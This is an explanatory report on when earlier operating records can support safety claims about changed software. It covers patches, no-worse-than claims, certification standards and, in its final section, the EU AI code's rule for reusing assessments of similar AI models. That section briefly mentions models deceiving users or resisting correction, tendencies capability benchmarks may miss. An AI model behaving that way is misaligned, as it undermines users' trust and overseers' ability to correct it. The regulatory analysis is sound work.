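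The rule is strict because small changes to software can have large effects. One wrong character can disable a program, whereas making a steel bracket slightly thinner usually weakens it only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded". They see no way to become confident that a fix has introduced no new fault except to run the changed program for a long time without seeing it fail.

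Restarting a test from zero after a repair can be too lenient, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Their case was a reactor protection system that had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. To show this with 99% confidence, it had to handle about 4,600 simulated demands in a row. If it failed partway, engineers would remove the fault, and a regulator might then treat the repaired program as completely new and set the same test again. Restarting gives no credit for the demands handled before the failure, but it also ignores the failure itself, which may be a sign of careless developers or an unusually hard problem. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing on any one attempt. If the repairs achieve nothing, it has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten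 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright still count a failure after the fault has been repaired. If all failure probabilities were equally plausible at the start, one failure raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 6,635. A program that fails on demand 1,000 then needs another 5,635 clean demands after the repair, over 1,000 more than if it had started again from zero, while one that fails on demand 4,602 needs another 2,033. The calculation assumes the repair made no difference, so it doesn't account for the benefit of removing the fault or the possibility that the repair introduced a worse one.

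Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that one might reasonably call IEC 61508's rule "too Draconian". They accept that operating hours from before a change are no longer a sample of the process an engineer wants to predict. But they regard those hours as only slightly less relevant, because small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically. Discarding those hours matters most for very demanding claims, where there is never enough evidence to begin with.

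Littlewood and Strigini give no figures for how rarely a change does serious harm, but their paper includes data from tests of a command and control system that suggest such harm is rare. Their statistical model assumes that developers try to fix each fault as it appears, so each stretch of operation belongs to a slightly different program. The estimated average time to the next failure still rose steadily, from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, so the behaviour of earlier versions was informative about later ones. But such models usually assume perfect fixes or average out short-term setbacks, so engineers cannot use them to determine whether the latest patch made the program less reliable.

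### What a no-worse-than claim adds

The unpatched controller's operating hours can support a claim about the patched one only if something connects the two versions. A no-worse-than claim connects them by stating that the patched controller fails no more often than the unpatched one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that several industries already rely on such claims under other names. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one. Littlewood and colleagues were surprised to find that nobody had worked out mathematically what such claims imply.

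The main limitation is that doubt about the change can add to doubt about the old version. Suppose the plant's engineer is 95% confident that the old version fails less than 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and 95% confident that the patch has not made it worse. If both beliefs are true, the patched version meets the same limit. In the worst case the two beliefs are never wrong together, so her 5% doubts add up to 10% and she can be only 90% confident that the patched version meets the limit. A longer record for the old version would reduce the first doubt but not necessarily the second.

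She can support the second belief in several ways. If the patch alters only the network code, and the routine that closes the valve runs on a separate processor, the patch has few ways to do harm. If both run on the same processor, the patch might still delay the closing routine or overwrite its memory. The manufacturer can also run regression tests, which repeat the old version's tests on the new one to check whether anything has stopped working. These catch gross damage well, but they provide little evidence about rare combinations of inputs that the original tests also missed.

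Sometimes the design of a change is enough to show that it can't make a particular kind of failure more likely. Salako and colleagues describe a safety system to which engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. If the monitor works as designed, the new system fails to act only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so its probability of failing to act can't be higher. This holds even if nobody knows which demands those are. For the valve, however, the argument covers only failures to close, because a second device that can close the valve can also close it when it should stay open.

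Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a new component that is better on its own can make the whole system less safe. This can happen if the specification misdescribes what the surrounding system needs and the new component follows it more reliably than the old one did.

The engineer might be able to use the manufacturer's history of earlier patches to estimate the chance that a new one is harmless. Under a formula given by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knew nothing about a development method beforehand, and then learned that it had succeeded in all n previous uses, should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to patches, 18 harmless ones in a row would support 95% confidence in the next, and 98 would support 99%. The patches would have to be comparable, and the manufacturer would have to know that none of them had made the controller worse, which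 again depends on customers reporting failures.

### How much the old record can contribute

Littlewood and colleagues consider a plant that replaces an old protection system with a new one built to the same requirements. Their assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Conservative Bayesian inference takes only these two beliefs and finds the highest expected probability of failure consistent with them.

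Before any tests of the new system, the answer is 0.11, or about one failure in nine demands. The assessor's 1% and 10% doubts add up to 11%, and under the worst prior the new system always fails in those cases. Ten demands without a failure bring the figure down to 0.005, and 1,000 bring it to 0.00104. But it never falls below 0.001, however many demands the new system handles. The assessor has said that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is at least as good as the old. Both statements are true if both systems fail exactly once in 1,000 demands, so the worst prior always includes that possibility.

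To get below this floor, she has to say more about how good the old system might be. If she can justify a 50% chance that it has no faults, her 90% confidence in the new system implies at least a 40% chance that the new one has none either. After 10,000 clean demands, the worst-case expected probability of failure is 0.000037, about one in 27,000.

Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one would still be too optimistic if she applied her complete prior for the old system to the new one. In one of their examples, the old system's expected probability of failure is about one in 1,000. After the new system has handled 10,000 demands without failure, the borrowed prior gives about one in 12,000, but the worst case consistent with her beliefs is about one in 7,200. Using the borrowed prior means assuming that the new system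 is as likely as the old one to be excellent or poor. Her beliefs also allow a less favourable pattern, in which the new system is no better than the old one where the old one is excellent, and only just good enough to survive the tests where the old one is poor.

Salako and colleagues instead calculate how much clean operation the new version needs before an assessor can be 95% confident that it meets a limit. In their example, a driverless car must have fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of human drivers. The developer is 90% confident that the car meets a target 100 times stricter. Without using an earlier record, the assessor needs to see about 76 million clean miles. The example is a move from one city to another, but the formula applies equally to a change of software. The table gives results for a developer who has the same 90% confidence in both versions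 and is 95% confident that the new one is no worse.

| Clean miles by the old version | Clean miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 5 billion | 62 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

If the old version has driven 460 million miles without a failure, the new one needs less than a quarter of the driving it would otherwise need. Beyond that point, more failure-free miles on the old version increase the driving the new one needs, for the same reason as with the driverless car's winter record. The extra miles favour the possibility that the old version practically never fails while the new one just misses the limit.

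None of the developer's stated beliefs rules out such a pair, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to it. The pair is also less absurd than it looks. The developer may be confident in the new version because its programmers used a better method. Better methods usually produce better programs, but the old version may have been an unusually good product of the worse method. Ten billion miles without a fatal event would suggest that it was, so the new version may well be worse.

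*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement. The developer must be 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Adding an independent monitor can meet this condition, because the reason for expecting an improvement does not depend on how good the old version was. Confidence that better methods produce better programs does not meet it.

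Under this assumption, the developer's confidence in the new version rises steadily as the old record grows. But until the new version has driven, even an unlimited old record can't raise that confidence above 95%, the developer's confidence in the improvement. If a regulator required no more than 95% confidence, the developer could in theory skip new road tests. For 99% confidence, the formula still requires about 167 million clean miles from the new version, compared with 242 million if the developer ignores the old record.

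The paper proves this only for an unlimited old record and does not show how quickly confidence approaches the ceiling. The developer also has to defend the 95% figure, which is in effect an estimate of how often changes of this kind backfire. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no practitioners who had put a number on such a belief. The valve controllers' patch would qualify as an unconditional improvement only if the manufacturer could show that it either does not change the closing routine or can only improve it.

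### Tracing what a change affects

A patch may make the service record out of date, along with other evidence in the safety case. Developers traditionally read through the argument by hand to see which claims still hold. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose automating part of this search.

In their scheme, the safety case gives a version number each time it mentions a design document. Each piece of evidence has its own version number and an "input manifest", which lists the documents it was based on and their versions. When a document changes, a program searches the manifests for older versions and marks the evidence that used them. With enough information, the program can also follow indirect links. For example, a component's life tests may supply a failure rate for a table of failure modes, and that table may be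 used to build a fault tree, which shows how separate failures could combine to cause an accident. New life tests would then make the fault tree suspect, even though its manifest lists only the table.

Their example is a system that estimates fuel levels in heavy road vehicles. If the engine runs out of fuel, it also stops powering the steering and brakes. The software ran five tasks in parallel, and an automated analysis of its design had shown that they could not block one another. Suppose an engineer simplifies the design by moving the work of one task into another. She updates the parts of the safety case that describe what the tasks do, and the design goes from version 1.0 to 1.1. The analysis still refers to version 1.0, so the program marks it as suspect and she knows to repeat it.

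Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tested such a tool, and its results would depend on complete manifests. The developer of the application that Ladkin and Littlewood describe believed that it did not use GPS, so nobody would have listed GPS reception as an input. The method can also mark tests unnecessarily. If a manifest lists a whole program as one item, correcting a spelling mistake on the display will mark every test of that program.

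The valve controllers' service record could also have a manifest listing the program version, sensor model and configuration at each site. After the patch, all 3.5 million hours would be marked as out of date. The engineers would then know which evidence to reconsider, but they would need a no-worse-than claim to decide how much of it to keep.

### How small differences add up

If a manufacturer justifies each new version by comparing it with the previous one, the doubts about the individual steps accumulate. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident at each of ten steps that the new version is no worse. If the errors are independent, she can be only 60% confident that all ten claims are true, and in the worst case only 50%.

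Reliability can also decline from version to version even if every comparison is accurate. Suppose an assessor accepts a new version as equivalent if its failure rate is at most 10% higher than its predecessor's. After ten generations, the failure rate could be up to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. With a 20% tolerance, it could be up to 6.2 times the original. The valve controllers' bound of 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ would rise above the SIL 2 band after two increases of 10%.

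Service records would rarely reveal a failure rate that drifts upward from version to version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase between two versions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an engineer would need about 1,400 failures of each. She can more easily prevent the drift by comparing every version with the original or with a fixed limit.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that designers of conventional products often redesign only the weakest parts of a trusted design, then test the new parts to prove that they are better. Successive products improve because each change comes with evidence of improvement, which is missing when each product only has to be about as good as the last.

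American medical device regulation allows chains of the second kind. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can bring a new device to market by showing the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. The new device may use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, so a chain can go back to a device sold before the 1976 law on medical devices, when most manufacturers did not have to prove safety to the FDA first. The FDA does not set a percentage by which a new device may be worse, so the 10% figure illustrates how a chain can drift and is not an estimate for medical devices.

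The predicate may itself have a bad record. US law generally allows a recalled device to serve as a predicate unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. This can be reasonable. A recall may concern a bad production batch rather than the inherited design, and a company that repairs a faulty design will naturally compare the repaired device with the original. In September 2023 the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance that advised manufacturers to choose predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems in design or use.

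### A new function in a proven design

A derivative that closely resembles its predecessor can still fail because of a new part. The Boeing 737 began carrying passengers in 1968, and the 737 MAX version entered service in 2017. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

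Earlier 737s had flown for decades without MCAS, so their record provided no evidence that MCAS was safe. That record could support claims about the parts Boeing had kept only if MCAS did not interfere with them, but it did, by taking control of the stabiliser.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the US aviation regulator listed a maximum stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees at a time, but the version that entered service could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. If the analysis had included an input manifest like the one Jaradat and Graydon propose, a routine check could have marked the analysis as out of date once Boeing recorded the higher limit in the design.

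## What do safety standards require before they accept service history?

An assessor who has to approve the patched valve controller will normally work from a safety standard. Standards for aviation, railways, cars and general industry cover most of the five premises, and they largely match on what an applicant must show about changes and problem reporting. But the number of service hours they require differs by factors of a thousand or more, and they also differ on whether any number of hours can replace evidence about how the software was built.

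### The conditions in aviation

Under DO-178B (1992), acceptance of a service history depends on configuration management, effective problem reporting, the stability and maturity of the software, the relevance of the earlier environment, actual error rates and the impact of modifications. The European aviation regulator, EASA, recognises its successor, DO-178C (13 December 2011), in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The list in DO-178C also includes the length of the service history, according to *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study by Thales Avionics for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

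These items cover all five premises. Configuration management and the impact of modifications fall under premise 1, that the component is still the one in the record. The relevance of the environment falls under premise 2, the length of the history under premise 3, problem reporting under premise 4 and error rates under premise 5. Stability and maturity fall partly under premise 1 and partly under premise 5, because a stable program has had few changes and few reported problems.

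Mutuel and colleagues list the detailed conditions alongside those of related standards. An applicant has to show that the hours were counted accurately and completely, that the earlier use exercised the needed functions in every operating mode, and that it included the relevant combinations of inputs. Any code that was inactive at the old sites must stay inactive at the new one. An engineer who checked the valve controller against these conditions would soon find that the old sites had few emergencies. On Ariane 5, the condition about inputs would have given engineers a reason to compare the rocket's trajectory with Ariane 4's.

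DO-178C sets no minimum number of service hours. The amount needed depends on the system's safety objectives, the criticality of the software, the differences between the original and new settings, and the applicant's other evidence. The applicant proposes a figure and a rationale in a certification plan, and the authority accepts or rejects them case by case.

### Why applicants rarely succeed

The FAA's 2002 handbook called the use of service history "extremely problematic" and attributed much of the difficulty to gaps in DO-178B. The standard refers to error rates without explaining how to calculate them, or whether one dangerous error should count for more than many trivial ones. It also gives no grounds for restarting the service period after a major change. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that service records usually describe a whole unit of equipment, so any claim about its software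 is extrapolated from the unit's performance.

Committees tried to fill these gaps and failed. One group discussed minimum service periods that would rise with the criticality of the software, but could not agree because the proposals came from software reliability, a field some members did not consider mature. Other attempts produced tables stating whether service history could fully or partly satisfy each objective in DO-178B, but the wider community did not accept them either. Ferrell and Ferrell attribute this to the difficulty of measuring what a development process contributes, so nobody can say how many hours of service would replace a missing design review.

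Even a careful applicant may not notice that the setting has changed. The handbook's example is the Patriot air defence system, which failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. Its designers had expected it to defend against aircraft for hours at a time, but at Dhahran it was defending against missiles and had been running for days. By then its uncorrected clock had drifted too far for it to work properly. Ferrell and Ferrell think this mismatch would have been harder to find in advance than Ariane 5's, because it lay in the definition of the whole mission.

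Fourteen years later, the method was still rarely used. Mutuel and colleagues turned the existing guidance into a series of questions for applicants and found that most sequences of answers led to the service history being discarded. They saw a possible use only at level D, where a failure has minor effects (aviation's levels run from A, for catastrophic failures, to E, for those with no effect on safety). Certification projects were considering such evidence for level D electronic hardware but not for software, so Mutuel and colleagues had no real software histories on which to try their methods.

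The study's two main reasons are that engineers had not agreed how well a reliability model must fit past failures before anyone may use it to predict future ones, and that the data airlines collect for maintenance are seldom detailed enough for certification. It recommends that manufacturers plan how to collect suitable data while designing a product, for example by building in functions to record the conditions of each failure and the time since the last reset. A manufacturer that waits until it wants to reuse the product will probably find that nobody kept the data.

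Aviation committees are again working on how to treat service history. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) commissions a supplement to RTCA's DO-178C standard on off-the-shelf and open-source software, which will cover levels C and D first and levels A and B in a later release. A separate report will cover service history, setting out where the members reached consensus and, where they did not, what information they would need to reach it. RTCA planned to complete that report by June 2025. The web page of the European group that shares the work, EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2*, lists the report as a draft with a target date of 30 June 2027.

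### How many hours are enough?

The second edition of IEC 61508 (2010) has the most explicit statistical requirements, though they are in a non-binding annex. For the strict end of each band, the annex calls for 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 at 95% confidence, and ten times as many for each higher level, up to 3 billion for SIL 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces the table with 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence, which must be a misprint for 4.6 million because higher confidence cannot require fewer hours. Schäbe and Braband cite 300,000 hours for SIL 1, the figure for the lenient end of the band. They also describe the annex as controversial and, in 2015, under revision.

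The railway standard EN 50129 is far less demanding. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, its 2003 edition, replaced in 2018, recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, along with a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Schäbe and Braband, who quote this recommendation, note that the standard gives no basis for the figures. At 95% confidence, a million failure-free hours support only SIL 1, and even the highest failure rate allowed for SIL 3 requires 30 million. The recommendation is therefore defensible only if the case for safety rests mainly on the safety analysis and other evidence.

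Car makers use ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from December 2018. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Clause 14 of part 8 covers proven-in-use arguments and limits the rate of observable incidents, which are failures that could violate a safety goal. The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL A, 10⁻⁸ for B and C, and 10⁻⁹ for D. To meet these limits, a component with no observable incidents needs 12 million hours of service for ASIL A, 120 million for B and C, and 1.2 billion for D.

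The ASIL D figure of 1.2 billion hours comes from applying the zero-failure formula at 70% confidence, which divides −ln(0.3), about 1.2, by the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At the more usual 95% confidence, the same limit would require 3 billion hours. A component whose failure rate is just above the limit would therefore have about a 30% chance of producing the required failure-free record, compared with 5% at the 95% level. Car makers can collect hours on this scale, since three million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would supply 1.2 billion hours in one year.

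ISO 26262 counts only incidents reported to the manufacturer, so the result depends on how likely incidents are to be reported. If owners and workshops report only half of all incidents, 1.2 billion hours without a report support 45% confidence instead of 70%.

Other rules are openly based on judgement. ED-153, a 2009 European guideline for software in ground-based air navigation services, does not allow service history at its strictest level. It requires a year (8,760 hours) without failure at the next level and six months at the one below. Mutuel and colleagues report that these periods come from engineering judgement and experience, and that applicants may not use reliability models to justify a service period. A year without failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 34 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

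Mutuel and colleagues also proposed minimum service periods for parts reused in aircraft: more than a million flight hours for level A, 10,000 for level B, 100 for level C and one for level D. The proposal starts from the permitted rate of each kind of aircraft failure, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic one, and allows for how often a failure of the reused part would cause it. The published hours match a contribution of one in 1,000 at every level. At level A, the part may fail once in a million hours because only one in 1,000 of those failures would lead to a catastrophe.

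The proposal is too lenient as a statistical test. A part that fails on average once in a million hours has a 37% chance of running that long without failing, so a clean record gives only 63% confidence that the part meets the limit. The proposal would even allow one failure in that time, which reduces the confidence to 26%. It also depends on the factor of 1,000, which the study concedes would be hard to substantiate. No certification project had used the method when the study appeared, and the study called for more research.

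### Changes and problem reports

The rules on changes are more consistent than the rules on hours. Under DO-178C, the applicant has to identify every change during the service period and analyse whether the history from before the change still applies. DO-278A, a companion standard for ground systems, is stricter. Uncontrolled changes to the running program may invalidate the history, and a failure may invalidate all history from before it was corrected. This partly settles when to restart the count of service hours, which DO-178B left open.

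Correcting a fault may not be enough to keep the service history valid. According to explanatory guidance published with DO-178C, the applicant should find out how a safety-related fault got into the software. If the developers generally follow a sound process and failed to follow it once, the history may remain valid. If the process itself was inadequate, the applicant has to look for similar faults and do further verification, and may lose all credit for the history. Littlewood and Wright count a failure even after its repair for much the same reason.

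For premise 4, the standards' requirements mostly concern the quality of the reporting system. DO-178C requires an applicant to assess whether the error history is complete and to explain any rising trend in problem reports. The worksheets in the FAA's 2002 handbook add practical questions from other industries, including whether the vendor told all its users that it was collecting problem reports, whether a repeated problem got several entries or only one, and whether the product displays an error message or might carry on with wrong results.

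Answers to such questions can expose a poor reporting system, but they do not give the probability that a failure is reported. An assessor may judge the reporting "effective" and then apply a table of hours that assumes every failure was reported. The valve controllers needed a reporting probability of about 86% to keep SIL 2, and no assessor could tell 80% from 90% with a questionnaire.

Daniels and Tudor objected that a million one-hour runs do not show that any copy will survive a second hour. DO-278A's rules for adding up the hours of several copies also bear on this objection. According to the official commentary, they are meant to ensure that at least one copy ran long enough to support a claim of stability. This deals with faults that appear only after a long run, provided that the longest recorded run exceeds the longest run in the new use.

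### Can history stand alone?

No major standard accepts a clean service record as sufficient evidence of safety, but they differ in how much other evidence it can replace. DO-178C treats service history as an alternative way to meet particular objectives and does not allow an applicant to consider it apart from the development process. According to Mutuel and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept service history at all for nuclear software at the highest level of criticality. Under British railway guidance, service history alone is unlikely to justify a technical change to a high-integrity system because the required failure rates are so low.

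IEC 61508 gives service history more weight. A developer who wants to reuse existing software in a safety function can show that its makers followed the standard, assess their methods after the fact, or show that the software is proven in use, which can replace evidence about development. For a proven-in-use claim, the software must have a clearly restricted and specified function, and the record must concern one specific configuration. The developer must still analyse and test whether the software suits its new purpose, and needs a safety manual that describes the software precisely enough for others to use it safely. A 2016 technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1, covers the proven-in-use route for pre-existing software.

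ISO 26262 similarly lets the car maker omit the parts of a reused component's development process that the service record covers, if the argument from that record succeeds. The maker still has to integrate the component into the new vehicle and test the result.

For space projects, *Reuse of existing software* (2011) is a handbook from ECSS, a body of European space agencies and industry associations. It offers guidance but sets no requirements of its own. It lists product service history as one of six groups of techniques for qualifying existing software. The others are verification, software design, hardware architecture, reverse engineering and examination of the development process. Projects collect the results in a software reuse file, and the handbook provides a template for a service history file with tables for the anomaly rate and its trend.

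UL 4600 (third edition, March 2023), a standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case for the complete product but does not prescribe a number of hours or miles. Prior use can be evidence within that case, but the developer must defend its relevance, as with any other evidence. Developers must also monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to show whether a claim in the safety case still holds in operation, so a service record remains open to correction after approval.

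| Standard and edition | Minimum exposure | Changes | Reporting | Alone or as a supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011) | None fixed; agreed case by case | Identify each change and assess whether earlier history still applies | Assess completeness of the error history; explain rising trends | Supplement |
| ED-153 (2009) | 8,760 failure-free hours at level 2, 4,380 at level 3; not allowed at level 1 | Analyse each change | Assess safety-related problems, which may count as failures | An authority may accept it as an alternative method |
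| IEC 61508 (2010) | 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, up to 3 billion for SIL 4, at 95% (not binding) | The record must concern one specific configuration | Failures must have been effectively detected and reported | Can replace development evidence, with analysis, tests and a safety manual |
| EN 50129 (2003 edition) | 1 million hours and 2 years for SIL 3 and SIL 4 | Document even minor changes | No separate condition in this recommendation | Supplement, with a safety analysis |
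| ISO 26262-8 (2018) | 12 million incident-free hours for ASIL A, up to 1.2 billion for ASIL D, at 70% | Analyse changes to the component and its use | Counts incidents reported to the manufacturer | Can replace development evidence for the reused part |
| ECSS handbook (2011) | Guidance only | Configuration management and control of adaptations | Anomaly rates in a service history file | Supplement |
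| UL 4600 (2023) | None fixed | Reassess the affected parts of the safety case | Monitor safety performance indicators | Supplement |

### Which rules would accept the valve controllers?

On hours alone, the controllers' record qualifies for the strictest level under the 2003 railway recommendation but for no level under ISO 26262. The 3.5 million hours and two years of service meet the railway recommendation for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the zero-failure bound puts the controllers only just inside SIL 2. The hours also exceed the million that Mutuel and colleagues proposed for level A. Each controller has run for about 17,500 hours, which is enough on its own to satisfy ED-153 at level 2. The whole fleet has less than a third of the hours that ISO 26262 requires for ASIL A.

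The annex to IEC 61508 is the most relevant of these rules for an industrial plant. For a function that runs continuously, it would allow SIL 1 at 95% confidence but not at 99%. For the emergency closing routine, it requires 300 demands without a failure even at SIL 1, and the old sites had only 40 emergencies.

None of the standards would accept the record in its present form, because the plant has only a count of hours and an empty file of failure reports. It would also need:

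- the program version and hardware at each site, with the date of every change;
- an analysis of what the patch affects;
- a description of the operating modes and inputs at the old sites, including the number of emergencies;
- the manufacturer's definition of a failure, its reporting procedure and any open problem reports;
- the periods when each controller was out of service;
- a safety manual, if the plant wants to use the proven-in-use route in IEC 61508.

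Only the manufacturer and its other customers could supply most of this, and some of it may never have existed. The plant can rely less on the record by changing its own design. Ferrell and Ferrell suggest limiting the harm that unknown software can do, for example with a separate monitor that checks its behaviour or a "wrapper" program that rejects invalid inputs and blocks unneeded functions. They warn that these additions make the system more complex and may make it less safe.

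For the closing routine, testing may be easier than collecting documents. The plant could put a patched controller on a test bench and simulate 300 emergencies similar in kind and frequency to those it expects. If the valve closed correctly every time, the result would meet the annex's figure for SIL 1 without relying on the old record, and it would apply to the version the plant intends to install.

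## How do developers and regulators let a new AI model rely on an older one's evidence?

The plant's engineers can test a patched valve controller with simulated emergencies because they know what an emergency looks like and what the valve should do. Nobody can list the equivalent situations and correct responses for a general-purpose AI model, which takes on tasks of almost any kind. Evaluators instead look for particular dangers, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. They also excuse a developer from one periodic report if it will release a more capable model within a month, so they evidently expected some models to be replaced before evaluators could finish much work on them.

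Some developers already struggle to keep up with safety reporting. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, gives two examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which first reached users inside a research tool, were both available well before their system cards, the documents in which developers report their safety tests. Campos could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini late or only published the results late.

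Many new models are updates or smaller versions of a model that evaluators have already examined, so developers want to reuse the earlier results. The European Union has a rule for this, and developers have their own.

### The EU's similar-model rule

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the similar-model rule. That chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation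 of people.

A developer has to complete a full assessment before putting such a model on the EU market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

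Appendix 2 of the chapter allows a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so one older model could serve as a reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. To qualify as a reference for a given risk, the older model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office received its Model Report.
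2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests against that reference:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, although the developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
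3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to suspect one.

The rule is a no-worse-than claim, like those engineers make about patched software. If the older model's risk is acceptable and the new model is no riskier, then the new model's risk is acceptable too. As with a patch, doubts about the two premises can add up.

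Only the second test requires a measurement. The other two depend on what the developer foresees or knows, so a developer that looks less carefully is more likely to pass them. This matters most for a model's tendencies, such as deceiving its users or resisting correction. Two models with the same abilities can use them differently, and capability benchmarks are not designed to reveal this. For loss of control, the comparison may therefore depend largely on what the developer knows about the new model's behavior.

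The wording of the tests differs between two published copies of the chapter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The copy quoted so far leaves the choice of benchmarks open, but its third test explicitly includes differences in architecture and in affordances, which are what a model's surroundings let it do. Giving an otherwise unchanged model control of other computers would be a difference in affordances. Under the Future of Life Institute's wording, the developer would have to consider that change as one of the "other reasonable grounds" for suspecting more risk.

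### How much margin does the comparison need?

The developer has to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error and missing information about the reference model. The chapter gives no number for this margin, and the right one depends on how precise the benchmarks are.

Suppose two equally able models are each expected to answer half the questions on a 200-question benchmark correctly. If chance affects their scores independently, the difference between the scores has a standard error of five percentage points. About one time in 20, the scores will differ by ten points or more. Chance could also hide a real difference of several points. The developer would need about 19,000 questions to reduce the ten-point margin to one point. It would need fewer, but probably still thousands, if both models answered the same questions and mostly got the same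 ones right.

A cautious developer with the 200-question benchmark would therefore require the new model to score well below the reference. But the chapter also allows equal scores "within a negligible margin of error" and lets the developer disregard minor gains. Two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same pair of scores if one subtracted a margin for error and the other called the difference minor. The AI Office could reduce this discretion by asking developers to report the number of questions and the margin of error along with the scores.

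Developers have to run light-weight benchmarks under the chapter's rules for proper evaluations, which include serious efforts to bring out everything a model can do. If a model scores low only because it lacked the right tools, its score doesn't show that it is less capable than the reference model.

### Older models and the role of silence

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment, but the developer must still know it well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Part of the evidence for these models is therefore that the developer hasn't learned of anything alarming.

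Under Appendix 2, a clean service record needs no minimum number of users or days in use. A model released on 9 July 2025 would have met the date condition after one day on the market. The aviation, railway and car industries' rules disagree about how many hours a component must run, but most require the applicant to give a figure. The appendix also doesn't require an assessment of how likely the developer was to hear of any harm, though the chapter elsewhere requires developers to monitor their models and track serious incidents.

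METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the rule into practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template, which does not necessarily represent METR's own view of good policy. The template restates the absence of "other reasonable grounds" as having no reason for concern "based on post-deployment monitoring or incident reports". It also introduces the whole procedure as being for models comparable to those with "established safety records". Appendix 2 doesn't require a record of any length, so a developer that treated this phrase as a requirement would hold itself to a higher standard than the code does.

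Under the second test, a new model can score no higher than its reference, apart from minor gains. The chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of July 2025. A developer that relies on a reference from that period therefore can't use the date condition to bring a much more capable model to market, but could use the condition for a cheaper model with the abilities of an older flagship. The AI Act also gave developers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply, so many of these references should eventually need an assessment themselves.

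### What a similar model is excused from

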